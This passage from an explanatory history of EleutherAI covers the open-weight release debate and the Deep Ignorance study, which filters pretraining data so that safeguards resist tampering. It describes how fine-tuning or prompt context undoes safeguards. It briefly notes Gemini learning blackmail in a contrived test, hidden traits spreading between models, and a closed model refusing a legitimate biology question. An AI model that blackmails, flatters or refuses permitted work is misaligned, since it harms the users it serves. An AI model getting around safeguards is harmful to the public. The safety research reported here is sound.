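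### The Common Pile and the research of 2026

EleutherAI also returned to training data. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them still in copyright. Authors objected, some sued companies that had trained models on the books, and in 2023 the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish rights group. In June 2025 EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, which its *Research Notes* describes as eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It is about nine times the size of the Pile and gives future models a safer legal basis, but anyone who wants to reproduce Pythia exactly still needs the original.

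Two research notes from 2026 follow up on discoveries made elsewhere. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a "student" model could pick up a preference for owls from number sequences written by a "teacher" model that liked owls, but reported that this happened only when both started from the same base model. EleutherAI found that the effect persists despite differences in starting weights, data order, training text, size and architecture, and that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. If that holds up, using a different base model for the student does not reliably protect against hidden traits in training data.

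*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since an effect could cross between different models and still depend on how the student is fine-tuned. Testing both conditions together would help settle the question.

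The other note concerns natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in May. One language model describes another model's hidden state in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. The descriptions are easy to read, but they may be false even when the reconstruction is good. Participants in EleutherAI's 2026 summer programme tested how robust the descriptions are to changes in the training seed, paraphrasing and edits to particular parts of the text. Paulo and Belrose made the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. Such work suits a small institute because testing a method costs far less than training a leading model.

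EleutherAI's output has grown a great deal. The Decoder reported 28 papers in the 18 months before the relaunch, and EleutherAI now counts more than 200 in all and over 100 million model downloads. The paper count includes the volunteer years and large collaborations, so it overstates what the institute's own staff have produced. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one person or automated program can download a model many times. Still, Pythia-70M has had more than 500,000 downloads in a single month, many of them probably for research or software testing, since the model is too small to be much use as a product.

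In late 2026 EleutherAI groups its research under the headings of open source AI, science and safety. Science includes evaluation, AI for scientific work, and "Interpretability Over Time", which covers learning dynamics and much of interpretability. Alignment no longer has its own heading. The closest current work, on open-weight safeguards (such as the 2025 Deep Ignorance project) and on deception, comes under safety and studies language models rather than game-playing agents. Open source AI covers models, training data and software, which the volunteers were already known for. The institute could not easily have given up this work, because no existing family of models would have been suitable for the Pythia experiments.

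## Open release and safety, from the early argument to safeguards for open weights

On its website, EleutherAI calls today's language-model technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", yet it releases its own models openly. In 2022 members argued that these models were too weak to add much danger and that safety researchers badly needed models they could study. This argument became harder to apply to open-weight models in general as other developers' releases approached the best closed models. By 2025 the institute was working on safeguards that would still work after someone downloaded and retrained a model.

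### The case for release in 2022

A member summed up the argument in an online forum soon after the GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out. The member argued that EleutherAI's models were far behind the most capable ones, so releasing them would do very little to hasten artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). But alignment research might well need large language models for its results to apply to such systems. The member hoped someone would use EleutherAI's models to find an alignment technique that still worked on superhuman models.

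Black and colleagues made the argument at greater length in the paper. They expected the groups pushing hardest for more capable AI to gain little from the release, because those groups already had stronger models. GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth-largest dense language model at the time (a dense model uses all its weights on every token). They also thought the most valuable secret, that making language models bigger worked, was already widely known.

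Leahy and Gao worked on the alignment part of the paper with Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. Alignment researchers had mostly studied agents that pursue a goal consistently, whereas a language model's apparent goals vary with its prompt. The four suggested looking inside models to catch deceptive computations before they affected behaviour, and testing whether a model's representation of human values, learned from human writing, could help train other systems. They also suggested prompting a model to play an agent and seeing whether it sought power. They thought models might even help with alignment research, but admitted that this could also speed up capabilities research.

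Another participant in the forum agreed that open models help safety research, but pointed out that researchers who do not care about safety can learn just as much from a public model and may accidentally speed up dangerous work. The participant also asked at what point people should stop opening up closed models for the sake of alignment.

In 2022 EleutherAI had good reason to claim that its models would not help the leading companies. But Black and colleagues expected the release to benefit mainly people with little money or infrastructure, and some of those people might misuse the models. They answered that the governments and companies able to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They offered no data for this, and it is plausible only while a downloadable model cannot help an individual do much damage. They accepted that their case "hinges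 crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and told other developers to think carefully about what they released, how and when.

The claim that researchers needed access has held up better. Black and colleagues could already cite studies that had used earlier public models to examine memorisation, truthfulness and how models store facts. The Pythia experiments and the tuned lens later needed full access to weights. But a company could in principle give selected researchers the same access in private, so the need for access is a weaker argument for releasing a model to everyone. The best reply is that the company would then choose who examines its models. It is still unknown whether any of this research will apply to superhuman systems.

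### Conjecture and the default of secrecy

Leahy went on to run Conjecture under nearly opposite rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, covers information that could do harm if it spread. The company set three levels of disclosure, kept a list of who knew about each secret or private project, and made Leahy the coordinator with access to all of them. It argued that alignment needs well-coordinated organisations that people can trust with resources, and gave this as a major reason for founding a company instead of supplying EleutherAI with more computing power. Conjecture explained elsewhere that making secrecy the default forced its staff to weigh the long-term effects of a finding before publishing it.

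Some critics saw this as a jump from one extreme to the other, with little public explanation. They also noted that the policy had no legal force, so Conjecture could abandon it just as suddenly. Leahy denied having changed position. He wrote that EleutherAI had never held, while he led it, that people should release everything. He said it had released particular models for particular reasons, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries it considered risky.

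The conditions in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper support what Leahy wrote about models, but outsiders cannot check what he wrote about withheld discoveries. Withholding discoveries also fits awkwardly with the institute's promise in March 2023 not to hide its research from the public. Huebner's rule two months later, that leaders must believe a project would not raise the risk of catastrophe, offered a way to reconcile the two. A group that means to publish everything has to choose its projects carefully, because it cannot withhold the results later. This is hard because researchers often cannot tell in advance what they will find.

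### Biderman's statement to the Senate forum

The 2022 argument depended on EleutherAI's models being weak. In her 2023 statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Biderman argued more broadly that openness itself makes AI safer. She wrote that closed models are not safe because "their dangers are just hidden". In her view, the safety filters on popular commercial models did more to make the models look safe than to make them safe, and people could easily get around them. She also criticized products sold in the name of AI safety, such as detectors of AI-written text, which experts knew to be unreliable. She accused companies of regularly suspending the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models.

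Much of Biderman's case concerned training data. Anyone can search the text that EleutherAI trained its models on, so writers can check whether their work is in it, and researchers can check whether a model is repeating text or composing it. This is an argument for fully open models, since weights alone don't allow these checks. She noted that even companies that still released their weights were increasingly withholding training details because openness had become a legal liability. She most wanted the senators to remember that the law on copyright and AI training needed clarifying.

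She also argued that secrecy wastes useful work. Google had described Minerva, a mathematics model, in June 2022, but mathematicians could not use it. Outside academics who had helped Google build a related model, Baldur, lost access to it when the project ended. Working with several partners, EleutherAI had set out to reproduce Minerva and had just released its first mathematics models.

Biderman was persuasive about inspection but gave the senators no specific remedy for the misuse of open-weight models. If people can get around the filters on a closed model, they can do more to an open-weight one. They can switch off any outside filter and train away the model's refusals, and no company can see them doing it or close their account. Two years later, Biderman provided the original idea for a study of a remedy for this kind of misuse.

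### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can make open-weight models safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse requests for knowledge it already has or to suppress that knowledge. Others could typically undo such safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights), whereas a model that never learned something has no suppressed knowledge to recover. In a blog post about the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complained that researchers had mostly tried to adapt techniques designed for closed models.

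The researchers chose biological threats as their test case. They used a harmless stand-in, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to such threats. As a precaution, the team did not release the text it had filtered out.

The filter has two stages, both built to detect an unwanted topic. For the first, a language model extracted about 6,000 telltale terms from 24,453 scientific papers, and a simple search passed every document with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could review the rest and separate those on the topic from those that only shared its vocabulary. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

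The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. The two main filtered versions relied heavily on the cruder keyword search. For the first 500 billion tokens, both left out every flagged document, about 8% of the total. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialist text. There, the "strong" filter removed everything flagged, about 9% of documents, while the "weak" filter kept nearly half of those because the classifier cleared them. The baseline was an unfiltered model trained for the same number of tokens, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filtering.

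The researchers also had to stop the models from scoring well without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and built a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

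For comparison, the team applied two existing safeguards to the unfiltered model. The first was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its hidden states. The second added latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the hidden states to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to resist. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, though filtering did better when the model judged answers separately and circuit breaking did better on ordinary multiple choice. Neither much harmed general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although EleutherAI reported a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. O'Brien and colleagues warned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

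The safeguards differed far more once the team tried to break them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. A small amount of this training returned the circuit-broken model to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the older safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, so a user could remove it by accident. The same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

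EleutherAI counts a model as tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered baseline, so a resistant model may still have learned a lot. The attack also took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They hoped that attackers would have more trouble finding good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. But they had not measured how much data or expertise an attacker would need for knowledge that was actually dangerous. Their models were also less capable than other open models of the same size, so the result may not hold for much stronger models.

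Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but none of the defences they tried worked when they also fine-tuned the model.

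The paper played this down somewhat, on the grounds that people who can search for such text can read it without a model's help. In an online forum in autumn 2026, one author admitted having judged the risk by the chatbots of 2025, whereas AI agents now give a great deal of help even to people who already know their subject. The author also worried that the paper had been too optimistic about filtering, which is not enough on its own to protect an open-weight model.

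### What filtering cannot do

Developers can filter technical facts out of training data because those facts come from a fairly small set of documents, but bad behaviour is harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, and may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

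Later work at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion, though it concerns fine-tuning data instead of pretraining text. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from example answers, including blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. EleutherAI's safety programme also covers deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and filtering is unlikely to help much with either.

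The newest test of filtering is discouraging even for factual knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing families of viruses restored the lost performance, for about $80 of computing time even with the largest models. This suggests that filtering offers little protection against someone who already has the right data, though it does not overturn the result for language models, because protein models are specialised and the largest here had only 3 billion parameters. The durability of filtering also matters for release decisions,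 since developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. None of them lists EleutherAI as an affiliation, but the paper provides context for the institute's work. They judged that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and worse on niche topics. It was unclear whether filtering could remove harmful skills closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. They also expected that enough fine-tuning on enough data would undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering laborious.

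A developer who accepts this has to decide before release whether a model would still be safe after someone tampered with it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI's safeguards team identified careful choice of training data and full-access audits as especially important. In a full-access audit, testers fine-tune a model before release to see the worst it could do. The team also listed releasing models in stages and withholding the weights of the riskiest ones.

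EleutherAI wants more people outside the large companies to study pretraining, because companies that filter their data disclose little about how they do it. With FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, it now runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator. The name suggests research similar to Deep Ignorance, but EleutherAI's website lists the programme without describing its projects or results.

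### Open-weight models in late 2026

EleutherAI's models are still far behind the frontier. The Deep Ignorance models have 6.9 billion parameters, and the team deliberately used its computing power for experiments rather than to make them competitive. The 2022 argument that releasing such models adds little dangerous capability therefore still applies to EleutherAI's models. The argument does not cover the institute's training software, data and evaluation tools, which developers of more capable models are free to use.

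*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cited a 2024 estimate that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. If the gap has stayed under a year, open-weight models reached a level of general capability similar to Opus 4's by mid-2026.

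A small test from September 2026 suggests how close open models have come to closed ones in one area. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded the answers. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their highest effort settings. At a lower setting, Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored 75%. One question and one grader are not enough to rank models, and Anthropic had a more capable model, Opus 5.5, which refused to answer. Because the question was legitimate, the refusal shows how biologists benefit from open models. It also shows that a closed model's developer can tighten safeguards after release, which a developer cannot do for a model people have already downloaded.

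EleutherAI can therefore still defend releasing its own models on the grounds it gave in 2022, but nobody can argue that a model like Kimi K3 is too weak to matter. Biderman's arguments about outside scrutiny still apply to such a model, though less fully if its developer keeps the training data secret. Those arguments have to be weighed against the risk of misuse, and nobody has measured how far filtering reduces that risk in a leading model. Özcan and colleagues say developers should release advanced models openly only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. That is stricter than anything EleutherAI has proposed, but it develops the condition that Black and colleagues attached to their own release.
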